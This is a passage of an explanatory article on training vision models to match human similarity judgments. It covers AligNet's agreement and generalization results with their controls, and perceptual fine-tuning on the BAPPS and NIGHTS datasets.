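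The main experiments used seven students, all Vision Transformers. Three were ImageNet classifiers of different sizes (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L). The others were CapPa, trained by captioning images, DINOv1 and DINOv2, both trained without labels, and a smaller SigLIP model. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), the fine-tuning takes several orders of magnitude less computation than training such models from scratch.

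### Agreement on THINGS

A gain after this procedure could come from the human choices, the teacher's other knowledge or more training. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore included two controls. In one, they ran the whole procedure with an unaligned teacher, SigLIP-So400m without the transformation. In the other, they left the student's weights unchanged and fitted a linear transformation to its representations, as they had done for the teacher. The table gives odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS.

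| Student | Original | Unaligned teacher | Linear transformation | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 39.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| ViT-B | 34.9% | 47.5% | 45.5% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | 34.8% | 49.3% | 44.4% | 60.8% |
| CapPa | 40.6% | 47.0% | 61.0% | 62.1% |
| DINOv1 | 46.8% | 47.9% | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| DINOv2 | 51.2% | 49.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 43.2% | 46.4% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

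About half of ViT-B's gain of 25.5 percentage points came from learning from the unaligned teacher, without any human similarity judgments. The human data accounts for the other 13 points. For DINOv2, the human data accounts for the entire gain, since learning from the unaligned teacher lowered its score.

As the linear column shows, CapPa and SigLIP got about 95% of their improvement from a linear transformation alone, so they must already have had most of the relevant features. The ViT-B classifier got only 41% this way. Full fine-tuning can teach a network to compute new features, and it most helped the ImageNet classifiers, which had the fewest relevant features to recombine.

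AligNet training also reversed the order of the three classifiers. ViT-S scored best before it and ViT-L scored best after, though only 1.3 points separate them. Larger networks did not agree more with people under ordinary training, but size may help a network learn about similarity when the training provides that information.

Pretraining was almost unnecessary for this test. A ViT-B that started with random weights and learned only from AligNet came close to the other students on THINGS. It did much worse at recognizing new categories from a few examples, so AligNet complements ordinary training but can't replace it.

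The researchers fitted the teacher to the THINGS dataset, so agreement on other human data is stronger evidence. On two multi-arrangement datasets, the students' rank correlations with people ranged from 0.04 to 0.49 before AligNet and from 0.66 to 0.75 after. When people rated pairs within one category, agreement improved for animals and cars, but not clearly for fruits, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect this is because THINGS contains more concepts related to animals and cars.

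AligNet hardly affected judgments of low-level distortion. On BAPPS, scores from the early layers of five students changed by at most two points in each of the six distortion groups. Most changes were improvements, but DINOv1 got worse on one part of the test.

### Three levels of abstraction

The Levels dataset separates broad distinctions from fine ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues recruited 508 people aged 18 to 50 and kept 473, leaving out those who didn't finish, failed too many attention checks or missed too many responses. Each person saw 330 triplets of ImageNet photographs in addition to the attention checks, and five people saw each triplet. The instructions explained that people could decide by meaning or by appearance. There were three kinds of triplets:

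- Coarse triplets show three different categories.
- Fine triplets show three images from the same category.
- Class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another.

ImageNet has far more classes of dogs and birds than of most other things. The researchers merged the classes into 717 broader groups and sampled evenly from them so that dogs and birds wouldn't dominate the test.

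The next table gives the percentage of triplets on which each student matched the majority answer, before and after AligNet training. The last row is the human reliability score, the average rate at which one person matched the majority of the other four.

| Student | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.1 → 67.1 | 51.3 → 58.9 | 92.2 → 93.8 |
| ViT-B | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
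| ViT-L | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| CapPa | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| Human reliability | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

Scores improved most on coarse triplets. The 93.5% improvement that the Max Planck Society reports is the relative gain of ViT-L, whose score rose by 33 percentage points from barely above chance. The human data also mattered most on these triplets, where students trained with an unaligned teacher scored between 49.4% and 58.8%. A linear transformation was again enough for CapPa and SigLIP, and for CapPa it beat AligNet by 0.7 percentage points.

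The gains on fine triplets are harder to attribute to human judgments. ViT-S reached 58.8% with the unaligned teacher and 58.9% with the aligned one, so the human data added almost nothing for ViT-S. It added 3 points for ViT-B and 7 for DINOv2. Any gain is surprising because THINGS contains little information about differences within a category. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that combining broad human groupings with the teacher's fine-grained similarities produces a better representation space at every level.

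DINOv1 had the highest score on fine triplets both before and after AligNet. AligNet didn't improve that score, but it avoided the drop that the two simpler methods caused. Learning from the unaligned teacher lowered DINOv1's accuracy to 59.8%, and a linear transformation lowered it to 60.9%.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) has since used Levels, THINGS and NIGHTS to test other vision models. The models generally agreed with people less on coarse similarity than on fine similarity. Coarse agreement correlated strongly with how well people could interpret a model's features, although this doesn't show that raising one would raise the other.

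### Scores above human reliability

Every AligNet student scored above the human reliability score on coarse and class-boundary triplets. This is possible because the researchers scored models against the majority answer, which is less noisy than one person's. Suppose four people pick the candelabra and one picks the cat. A model that picks the candelabra scores 100% on that triplet. Each of the four people matches the majority of the others, but the fifth doesn't, so the human score is 80%.

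The difference can be large when people disagree a lot. Suppose everyone independently has a 70% chance of picking the most popular image and a 15% chance of picking each of the others. The human score would be about 62%, close to the actual figure for coarse triplets. A model that always picked the most popular image would match the majority about 89% of the time. Real triplets vary in difficulty, so 89% isn't an estimate of the ceiling for Levels, but a score of 68.6% may leave considerable room for improvement.

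The researchers scored models on THINGS against individual answers, so even the best possible model can't be expected to exceed the noise ceiling, and no AligNet student exceeded it.

### Uncertainty and response times

People take longer over decisions they find difficult. On Levels, the median response took 2.04 seconds for class-boundary triplets, 3.07 for fine ones and 3.25 for coarse ones. Within each type, people also responded more slowly to triplets on which they disagreed more. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used response time as a stand-in for human uncertainty, and compared it with the entropy of a model's three probabilities:

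$$H = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} q \log q$$

Entropy is 0 if one pair has all the probability and 1.10 if the three pairs are equally likely. It is 1.03 for probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 0.83 for probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Before AligNet training, the rank correlation between entropy and response time on coarse triplets ranged from −0.01 to 0.18. Afterwards it ranged from 0.48 to 0.51 according to the article's main text, but was close to 0.4 according to its supplement. An unaligned teacher helped less, and it lowered DINOv2's correlations for all three types of triplets.

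Because none of the training used response times, this match suggests that the probabilities from VICE captured information about which comparisons people find difficult, and that this information passed to the teacher and then to the students.

### What changes inside the network

The original ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colors or backgrounds. After AligNet training, lizards were close to other animals. To see whether this pattern was general, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how the distances between ImageNet photographs changed, relative to the typical change in the same model. ViT-B had learned a hierarchy of categories that was not in the labels. The average change was −1.73 standard deviations for two images of the same narrow category, such as two golden retrievers; −1.51 for two of the same everyday category, such as a poodle and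 a golden retriever; and −0.75 for two of the same broad category, such as an owl and a poodle. For images from different broad categories, such as an owl and a truck, it was +0.40.

With the unaligned teacher, two images of the same narrow or everyday category moved farther apart instead. The researchers asked 49 people to rate the similarity of 200 pairs of same-category photographs, chosen from those on which the two versions of ViT-B disagreed most. Some pairs differed in style; for example, one photograph was in color and the other in black and white. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the AligNet version's similarities and −0.12 with the other version's. All 49 people gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the AligNet version treated as more alike. However, the researchers told them to ignore superficial visual features, so the experiment tests agreement about meaning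 rather than overall resemblance. The pairs were also extreme cases, chosen because the two models disagreed on them.

Later studies found similar improvements with other data. Born and colleagues used judgments in which people chose the two images most similar to a query. Without further fitting, AligNet training raised accuracy from 38.6% to 57.9% for ViT-B, from 47.1% to 57.1% for SigLIP and from 53.6% to 57.7% for DINOv2. Fitting a linear transformation to the new judgments added at most 2.4 points to the AligNet versions, compared with 5 to 11 points for the original models. AligNet training had therefore already captured most of what a fixed linear transformation could learn from these judgments.

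*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) broke down the similarity structure of 162 models into 50 dimensions per model and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in other models. The recurring dimensions mostly reflected interpretable object concepts. AligNet training made these shared dimensions more prominent in eight of the nine models tested. It also improved predictions of human odd-one-out choices and of activity in the macaque inferotemporal cortex. The neural recordings are the more independent test, because the human choices came from THINGS, which had already shaped the teacher.

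### Whose similarity judgments?

Every AligNet label comes from one teacher, which doesn't distinguish between people. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that people's representations may vary systematically between individuals and cultures, but the labels can't represent these differences. If two equal groups of people confidently disagree about a triplet, it gets the same probabilities as a triplet everyone is unsure about. The participants in Levels all spoke fluent English and were 50 or younger, so a high score on it doesn't show agreement with people in general.

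The students can also inherit the teacher's mistakes, because they have no human answers with which to correct its labels. Their representations were very different before AligNet training and much more alike after it, so their remaining errors may be more alike too. Students can still outscore the teacher, as CapPa, DINOv2 and SigLIP ViT-B did slightly on THINGS and every student did on fine triplets.

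Human judgments also contain errors and contradictions, so Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable in a technical system. The loss rewards a student for matching the teacher's probabilities whether or not the human choices behind them were sensible.

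## Does AligNet improve generalization, and is the human data the cause?

Most users will care whether a vision model agrees with people only if the model also performs better on their tasks. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced AligNet, it said that bringing models closer to human knowledge makes them more robust and better at generalizing.

Earlier work gave some reason to expect AligNet to improve generalization. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 computer vision models and found that those that agreed closely with people were more robust to natural adversarial images and distribution shifts. Few-shot accuracy had a U-shaped relationship with agreement, so models with very high or very low agreement tended to do better than those in between. Because the study compared existing models, it can't show what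 happens when training raises a given model's agreement with people, as AligNet does.

### Learning from one example

Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to each network's frozen representations, both before and after AligNet training. In the hardest test, they trained the classifier on only one labeled image per class. They tested four models on ten datasets, including bird species, flowers, pet breeds, textures, scenes, land use and the thousand classes of ImageNet.

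One-shot accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 cases, and the overall gain was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Some gains were very large; DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds, for example, rose to 2.7 times its original value. Accuracy also improved on most datasets when the classifier got ten images per class.

AligNet takes its triplets from ImageNet photographs, so a higher score on ImageNet might only reflect extra training on those photographs. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that DINOv1 and the ViT-B classifier had already trained on ImageNet and still improved at one-shot ImageNet classification. The labels must therefore have added something beyond familiarity with the photographs, but they contain the teacher's knowledge as well as the influence of the human choices.

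Muttenthaler and colleagues also describe AligNet as complementary to other few-shot methods such as Tip-Adapter. They infer this from their 2023 results, in which adding the gLocal transform to Tip-Adapter made two CLIP models more accurate on CIFAR-100. They don't report testing AligNet itself with Tip-Adapter.

### Difficult photographs, corruptions and drawings

The next tests used ImageNet and its variants, again with a linear classifier on frozen representations. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points across all models and test sets. The table gives the average change for four of the sets. ImageNet ReaL consists of ordinary ImageNet test photographs with corrected labels.

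| Test set | Images | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies | +5.6 |
| ImageNet-C | Corrupted photographs | +1.8 |
| ImageNet ReaL | Ordinary photographs, corrected labels | +1.5 |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions | +1.4 |

Accuracy improved most on ImageNet-A, where every model in the main comparison gained, by up to 9.5 points, and CapPa's score rose to 1.6 times its original value. Scores were still low after AligNet training, at 15.2% for the ViT-B classifier and 37% for SigLIP ViT-B, while Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%.

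AligNet training moves images of the same kind of object closer together even when they look different, which could make the backgrounds in ImageNet-A less misleading. It has no comparable way to handle blur or an unusual drawing style. Muttenthaler and colleagues make the same distinction and don't expect the method to help with errors caused by corruption or artistic rendition. The SigLIP models became slightly worse on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, although the average changes are positive.

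The results for three generations of image-and-text models suggest that stronger models benefit less from AligNet. CLIP, the oldest and weakest, generally gained more than SigLIP, though it still scored lower. SigLIP2, a newer, stronger version of SigLIP, gained less. It improved on most of the few-shot and BREEDS tests, but the effect on the ImageNet variants was negligible or harmful.

One likely reason is that a student nearly as good as the teacher, SigLIP-So400m, can learn little from it. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest using the largest SigLIP2 as a stronger teacher. Until someone tries this, the gains for older models are weak evidence of how much AligNet would improve the best current ones.

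### Removing the human data from the teacher

A small model that learns from a large one may improve because of the large model rather than the human judgments. To separate the two causes, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared students of the aligned teacher with students of the unaligned teacher, which labels triplets without the transformation fitted to human choices. The comparison covered 110 combinations of model and dataset, all with one labeled image per class.

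The two sets of students differed much less from each other than the AligNet students did from the original models. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that the few-shot gains come largely from the teacher model and the distillation method. The human data added a small further improvement in 80 of the 110 cases, and this effect was significant in an analysis of variance (p < 0.01).

The same models and datasets appear many times in these 110 cases, and every student learned from a version of the same teacher, so the cases aren't independent. The analysis of variance accounts for repeated measurements on the same datasets. It supports the claim that the human data helps on average, but a low p-value doesn't mean the effect is large, and the human data didn't help in 30 cases.

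The human data had a much larger effect on agreement with people than on learning from few examples. The 2023 study of linear transformations found a similar imbalance, so large gains in agreement seem to bring only small gains in few-shot learning.

The one-shot improvement probably doesn't come mainly from moving images of the same category closer together. That should help a classifier with one example per class, and AligNet training did bring these images together in ViT-B. But in the control, training with the unaligned teacher moved them farther apart relative to other images, and students of unaligned teachers still got most of the one-shot improvement. Some other information from the teacher must matter more, such as which visual features are worth representing.

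Even the small remaining difference may come only partly from what people judged to be similar. The transformation changes the size of the teacher's similarities as well as their order, and the size determines how confident the labels are. A less confident label gives the student more information about the two pairs that the teacher didn't choose. Only the aligned teacher has learned a human level of uncertainty.

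A stricter control would rescale the unaligned teacher's similarities, keeping their order, so that its labels are as uncertain as the aligned teacher's. Another would fit the teacher to scrambled human choices, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did for the gLocal transform in 2023.

### Is BREEDS a fair test?

AligNet training improved every model on all four BREEDS tasks, in which a classifier must recognize new members of broad categories. The models that started with the lowest scores gained the most. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that the human part of the AligNet data matters more for these tasks than the part from the teacher model, because the teacher itself improved on all four tasks after AligNet training and some students outperformed it on Entity-30.

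The teacher's improvement is the better evidence that the human data is the cause. A model can't learn new facts from its own labels, and these labels differ from the teacher's original similarities mainly in the transformation fitted to human choices. However, AligNet also trained the teacher on ImageNet photographs, from which BREEDS is built, and on triplets in which two images always came from the same cluster. Training the teacher on its own untransformed labels would show how much these other changes contribute. Muttenthaler and colleagues report the unaligned-teacher comparison for one-shot accuracy but not for BREEDS.

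The students' advantage over the teacher is harder to interpret. Some of them had already learned the labels of all thousand ImageNet classes, which BREEDS combines into broader groups. They could have outperformed the teacher by combining its knowledge with their own, even if the human judgments contributed nothing.

The 2023 study provides more direct evidence that human judgments can help with broad categories, because the gLocal transform used no stronger teacher. The transform improved the CLIP models on both Entity tasks, and scrambling the human choices removed the average few-shot benefit. However, these results don't show how much human judgments contributed to AligNet's gains.

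BREEDS is also a weaker test on new categories for AligNet models than it was designed to be. AligNet's training triplets come from all of ImageNet, so they can include the subclasses that BREEDS holds out.

The individual photographs may overlap too. The published article lists 167,592 images for Entity-13 and 153,565 for Entity-30, while ImageNet's whole validation set has 50,000. If these are the test images, most of them come from the ImageNet training set, which is also the source of the triplets. The ImageNet classifiers had already been trained on those photographs before AligNet training, but for models trained on other collections, part of the gain could come from the added exposure to ImageNet photographs.

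Finally, the tasks closely match what AligNet teaches. Each one requires a model to sort images into 13 to 30 broad groups, and AligNet mainly improves the layout of broad groups. Muttenthaler and colleagues made this connection clear by training a ViT-B from random weights on AligNet triplets alone. They trained it for a million steps with 1,024 triplets each, enough for about 100 passes through ten million triplets.

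This model performed as well as the pretrained students on Entity-13 and Entity-30, and slightly worse on Living-17 and Non-living-26. But its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was only about 27%, compared with 56% for SigLIP ViT-B, which is the same size, and it also did much worse on the ImageNet variants. So a model can evidently do well on BREEDS without the detailed knowledge that other tasks require. Muttenthaler and colleagues also conclude that BREEDS and THINGS are closely related to the benefits of AligNet, and that ordinary pretraining provides other important abilities.

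BREEDS is still a reasonable test for models that need to recognize broad categories, but it can't establish that AligNet makes models robust in general, or that broad structure has to come from human judgments. Mehta and Bonner produced human-like structure by training a network on a few coarse labels, with no similarity judgments. Their network kept its advantage over a 1,000-class network even when they reduced both representations to the same small number of principal components, so the 1,000-class network did not simply have the same structure obscured by finer details. A teacher fitted to broad category labels such as animal, vehicle and food might give students much of the same benefit on BREEDS, and comparing it with the human-aligned teacher would show what the judgments add.

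### Which triplets, and how many?

Students trained on completely random triplets had consistently and substantially lower one-shot accuracy than those trained on AligNet's cluster-based triplets, probably because random triplets rarely contain related images.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also used ImageNet's labels to build triplets, with two images from the same class and one from a different class. These worked practically as well as triplets built from the clusters. Although the clusters come from the human-aligned teacher, their human-like structure doesn't seem to matter for one-shot accuracy, as long as each triplet contains two related images. Unlike the label-based method, the clusters can be used for image collections without labels.

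Using more triplets helped, with diminishing returns, and using more distinct photographs helped only slightly. Reducing either to a hundredth, which would leave about 100,000 triplets or 13,000 photographs, preserved most of the few-shot benefit. Generating much more data of the same kind is therefore unlikely to help.

This result complicates the usual explanation of why direct training on THINGS fails. THINGS has far more than 100,000 triplets, but they cover only 1,854 images. The small set of images probably encourages overfitting, but Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that direct training also fails because the triplets are random and each records a single choice instead of probabilities.

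A more direct test of human data may therefore be practical. People could judge 100,000 well-chosen triplets, since the participants in Levels gave about 156,000 answers, though to only some 30,000 different triplets. Students could then be trained directly on the human answers instead of a teacher's labels. If they improved as much as AligNet students do, that would support human judgments much more strongly than the current control does.

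### Larger students gain more

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared three ImageNet classifiers with 22 million, 87 million and 305 million parameters. With ten labeled images per class, AligNet training raised their average accuracy by 2.4, 6.3 and 8.3 points. On all four BREEDS tasks, the smallest classifier was the best before AligNet training and the largest was the best afterward.

The larger classifiers started lower on BREEDS and so had more room to improve, but this doesn't explain why they finished ahead. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that a larger network can more easily absorb the added information about broad categories. Three models trained on the same dataset are limited evidence for a general rule. The teacher is larger than all of them and gained the least on BREEDS, so a model's starting ability also matters. The comparison also doesn't show whether larger students make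 better use of the human judgments or just learn more from a strong teacher.

### Later studies with the released models

Other researchers have since used the AligNet models, but mostly to study agreement with people and brains. Mahner and colleagues found that AligNet training made widely shared dimensions more prominent, but they did not test whether the models classified new images better. Across 101 of the models in their main sample, the prominence of these dimensions had almost no correlation with ImageNet accuracy (−0.04), so they can become more prominent without the model becoming a better classifier. Born and colleagues also measured agreement with people rather than generalization.

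Neither study is fully independent of the original one. Born helped develop AligNet, and Mahner and Hebart, who both worked on the study of shared dimensions, have published other research with Muttenthaler. According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, which reuses the Levels dataset, the benefits of human alignment depend on the task. The paper cites earlier findings that alignment helps a model retrieve similar images but may hurt classification.

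Most of the evidence that AligNet improves generalization still comes from its developers. Muttenthaler and colleagues have released the aligned models, the labeled triplets and the training code, so other teams can repeat the comparisons with the original models. To check how much the human data contributes, they would also need students trained with an unaligned teacher, ideally one whose labels are as uncertain as the aligned teacher's.

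## What does training on judgments of visual appearance add?

AligNet's human data comes from THINGS and can't show which of two fox pictures people find more similar to a third. That judgment depends on pose, layout, color and the number of objects. Many practical tasks, such as estimating depth or finding a particular jacket in a catalog, depend on the same properties.

The two main datasets of appearance judgments are BAPPS, which covers distortions of small image patches, and NIGHTS, which covers whole images. In both, people see a reference and two variations of it and choose the variation that looks more like the reference, so random guessing is right half the time.

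### Distorted patches and LPIPS

Engineers who compress or restore images need to measure how different the result looks from the original. Comparing pixel values works poorly. For example, blurring is very visible but changes them only a little. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, tested whether comparing activations inside a neural network works better.

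For the test, they built BAPPS, a dataset of 484,000 human judgments of image patches 64 pixels wide. Some patches have noise, blur, color shifts, warping or compression artifacts. Others are the output of real algorithms, such as ones that enlarge or colorize photographs. A patch this small often doesn't show what the object is, which limits how much meaning influences people's judgments.

Their metric, LPIPS, measures the distance between images $x$ and $x_0$ as

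$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{N_\ell}\sum_{p}\big\|w_\ell\odot\big(a_{\ell p}(x)-a_{\ell p}(x_0)\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $a_{\ell p}$ is the list of activations at position $p$ in layer $\ell$, scaled to length 1, and $N_\ell$ is the number of positions in that layer. The weights $w_\ell$ are fitted to the human judgments and set how much each feature counts.

Even without these fitted weights, networks trained with or without labels agreed with people much better than the standard formulas did. Untrained networks did much worse than trained ones. Ordinary training therefore teaches a network a good deal about visible differences, and the human judgments only refine what it learns. When Zhang and colleagues instead fitted a function directly to the judgments, it failed to generalize.

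They also pointed out a limitation of using a single similarity score. A red circle resembles a red square in color and a blue circle in shape, so which one seems more similar depends on whether the person is thinking of color or shape.

### NIGHTS and DreamSim

In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) moved from patches to whole images. They made 100,000 triplets with the image generator Stable Diffusion, using the same prompt, "an image of a" followed by a category, for all three images in a triplet. The three images therefore show roughly the same kind of thing but differ in pose, viewpoint, color, shape or number of objects.

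The researchers wanted judgments that people make automatically and agree on. They collected answers in ten rounds and dropped a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed. They also discarded all answers from the roughly 20% of participants who failed a check in which one of the variations was the reference itself. NIGHTS consists of the 20,019 triplets that were left with at least six unanimous answers.

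If people had chosen at random, six answers would all match only about 3% of the time, so most of the remaining labels should reflect real agreement. The best possible score on NIGHTS is close to 100%, compared with a noise ceiling of about 67% on THINGS. But the filter removed four-fifths of the triplets, so a high score on NIGHTS shows only that a model agrees with people in clear cases.

DreamSim is a metric that combines the representations of the models DINOv1, CLIP and OpenCLIP (an open-source version of CLIP). Before any training on NIGHTS, it agreed with 90.8% of the human choices. Fu and colleagues raised this to 93.4% by training a small network on top, and to 96.2% by adjusting the models themselves.

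Training on NIGHTS also improved agreement on BAPPS but reduced it on THINGS. Fu and colleagues suggest that people making automatic judgments focus on appearance more than on object category. A simpler explanation is that all three images in a NIGHTS triplet come from the same category, so category can never decide the answer, and training doesn't reward a model for representing it.

DreamSim's judgments do depend on content, however. Replacing the foreground with noise changed its choices more than replacing the background did. People also preferred its results in searches for pictures similar to a given one. On artistic renditions from ImageNet-R, they favored DreamSim's results 36.8% of the time, compared with 28.7% for OpenCLIP and 19.5% for DINOv1.

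### The training method

Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, asked whether the same training also helps models with tasks other than judging similarity. They fine-tuned five Vision Transformers, and a combination of three of them, on NIGHTS.

If $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the cosine distances (1 minus cosine similarity) from the reference to the first and second variation, the loss is

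$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\; m-(d_0-d_1)\,\bar y\big)$$

where $\bar y$ is 1 if people chose the second variation and −1 if they chose the first. The margin $m$, which is 0.05, is the lead that the chosen image must have before the loss reaches zero. This is called a hinge loss.

Suppose the distances are 0.30 and 0.28 and people chose the second image. The model ranks the images correctly, but the second is closer by only 0.02, so the loss is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. If people had chosen the first image, the loss would be 0.07. Once the chosen image is closer by at least 0.05, the triplet no longer affects training. AligNet's loss, in contrast, trains a model to reproduce a particular degree of uncertainty, which would make little sense for unanimous answers.

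NIGHTS is small for adjusting a whole network, so Sundaram and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two narrow matrices, scaled by a constant $s$:

$$W' = W + sBA$$

A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries. At rank 16, the setting used here, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they have 24,576 entries to learn. Fu and colleagues had trained about 0.67% of each model's parameters this way and got better agreement than by fine-tuning all of them. LoRA limits how the network can change, but it doesn't directly penalize the loss of earlier abilities.

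Some tasks need information about each part of an image. A Vision Transformer divides an image into small squares and computes a local vector for each, plus one summary vector for the whole image. The human labels record only which whole image looks more similar. To make these labels affect the local vectors, Sundaram and colleagues averaged those vectors, attached the average to the summary vector, and applied the hinge loss to the result. Training adjusts every local vector because each contributes to the average.

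### Gains in segmentation, depth, counting and retrieval

For segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel, Sundaram and colleagues froze DINOv1 and DINOv2 and trained one linear layer on the local vectors. They tested both models on five datasets, using two measures for each. Fine-tuning on NIGHTS improved 16 of the 20 results, including all ten for DINOv1 and six of the ten for DINOv2. The four results that got worse were on datasets that had been part of DINOv2's training data. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on different images may have left the model less well adapted to these datasets.

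Depth estimation improved in 27 of 36 comparisons, but the two models again differed, with DINOv1 improving in 17 of 18 and DINOv2 in only 10 of 18. Having already trained on the data can't fully explain DINOv2's weaker result, because it improved on all six measures for SUN-RGBD, which was also in its training data. The 36 comparisons are far from independent, because the six measures score the same predictions in different ways.

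In the counting tests, the researchers predicted the number of objects in each test image from the counts of the training images closest to it. Fine-tuning on the judgments reduced error in 35 of 36 comparisons across six models, three datasets and two measures. It may have helped because many NIGHTS triplets vary in the number of objects. On FSC147, where images can contain hundreds of objects, even the best fine-tuned model was off by 41 on average, so the method is more promising for small counts.

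Instance retrieval means finding the same individual item in another picture. Given a customer's photograph of a garment, the models searched 21,438 shop images for a match. Fine-tuning improved retrieval for every model. The next table shows how often the first result was correct, and the counting errors on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with a few simple objects. The last column shows average accuracy on seven datasets of natural images, which fine-tuning lowered. SynCLR is a model trained on generated images.

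| Model | Average counting error (CLEVR) | Correct garment found first | Natural-image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv1 | 1.25 → 1.08 | 8.0% → 11.7% | 84.6% → 82.0% |
| DINOv2 | 1.18 → 0.84 | 6.0% → 9.0% | 86.6% → 84.6% |
| CLIP | 1.09 → 0.81 | 4.6% → 8.6% | 82.5% → 82.0% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.97 → 0.80 | 14.9% → 16.9% | 86.3% → 82.0% |
| SynCLR | 1.05 → 0.98 | 4.9% → 8.4% | 82.8% → 82.2% |
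| DINOv1, CLIP and OpenCLIP combined | 1.10 → 0.83 | 13.5% → 23.4% | 89.4% → 88.1% |

Better retrieval can also help a larger model. OpenFlamingo, which handles images and text, can learn a task from a few labeled examples in its prompt. Sundaram and colleagues used each vision model to pick the three examples closest to the image OpenFlamingo had to classify. OpenFlamingo was more accurate with examples picked by the fine-tuned models on four datasets, which included retinal scans and scenes from a computer game. Results were similar with IDEFICS2, another multimodal model.

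*Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that models trained on human judgments also make it easier to work out from brain activity which image a person is seeing.

### Losses in ordinary classification

Classification of natural images got worse in 35 of 42 combinations of model and dataset, and five of the seven improvements were on a single dataset. On the other six datasets, accuracy fell in 34 of 36 cases, by 2.8 percentage points on average and by up to 6.7. These tests used a linear classifier on frozen representations, as the gLocal and AligNet studies did, so the choice of classifier doesn't explain why those methods helped and this one did harm.

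Results on specialized images, such as satellite pictures and medical scans, changed little in most cases. Results were mixed on tasks about the structure of a scene, with consistent gains on a few tests of an object's position or orientation.

Sundaram and colleagues suggest that training on NIGHTS hurts fine-grained classification because images that look alike may belong to different categories. The loss could also separate images that belong to the same category. Suppose the reference shows a brown dog lying down, and the variations show a brown dog lying down and a white dog standing. People choose the first variation, and training can lower the loss by moving the white dog away from the reference, although classification would work better with the two dogs close together. The gLocal transform and AligNet rarely create this conflict because they mostly learn from triplets in which the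 odd one out is a different kind of thing.

The damage isn't inevitable, though. When Fu and colleagues used DreamSim to classify images by their nearest neighbors, it beat the other metrics on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects, and roughly matched DINOv1 on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

In the garment test, performance rose quickly early in fine-tuning, then declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed above the original model's. Better agreement with the training judgments therefore doesn't guarantee a more useful representation, even for a task that benefits from training on them.

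### Which human judgments help?

Some of these gains might have come from extra training of any kind. To check, Sundaram and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with 13,900 triplets from each of four sources: NIGHTS, BAPPS, THINGS and ImageNet. Each ImageNet triplet had two images from one class and one from another, and used no similarity judgments.

Training on NIGHTS produced the largest improvements in counting, garment retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation. In counting and retrieval, training on BAPPS or ImageNet made little difference, and training on THINGS made the models worse. On the classification datasets, the original model usually did best, and training on BAPPS or ImageNet often reduced performance less than training on NIGHTS did.

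The researchers attribute the advantage of NIGHTS to its intermediate level of similarity. The distortions in BAPPS are too minor to teach a model much about objects, while THINGS concerns broad concepts. Learning to place shirts near trousers and far from elephants can help a model recognize a new kind of clothing, but it doesn't help the model find a particular striped shirt. This is why THINGS could be useful for few-shot learning but harmful when searching for a specific item.

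The datasets also differ in reliability, so the content of the judgments may not be the only reason. Every NIGHTS label is based on answers from at least six people, whereas nearly every THINGS triplet has a single, often noisy answer. The hinge loss treats each answer as certain and penalizes any triplet that falls short of the full margin, without the safeguards used in AligNet or the gLocal transform.

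The comparison therefore shows that this way of using THINGS is a bad idea for these tasks, but not how much of the difference comes from the level of similarity. Collecting several answers per THINGS triplet and keeping only the unanimous ones would make the two datasets more comparable. The generated images in NIGHTS probably don't explain its effects, since SynCLR had already been trained on generated images and changed in much the same way as the other models.

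Agreement on appearance also predicts interpretability less well than agreement on broad meaning does. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* found no significant correlation between a model's agreement with people on NIGHTS and how well people could interpret its features.

### Starting with human judgments

All the methods so far adjust a model that has already learned from a large dataset. In *Beginning with You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead started with the human judgments. They trained the image half of a CLIP model from random weights on NIGHTS, using the same hinge loss, then trained the whole model on 15 million captioned images. They call this perceptual initialization. The first stage took about 3 GPU-hours, compared with about 3,800 for the second.

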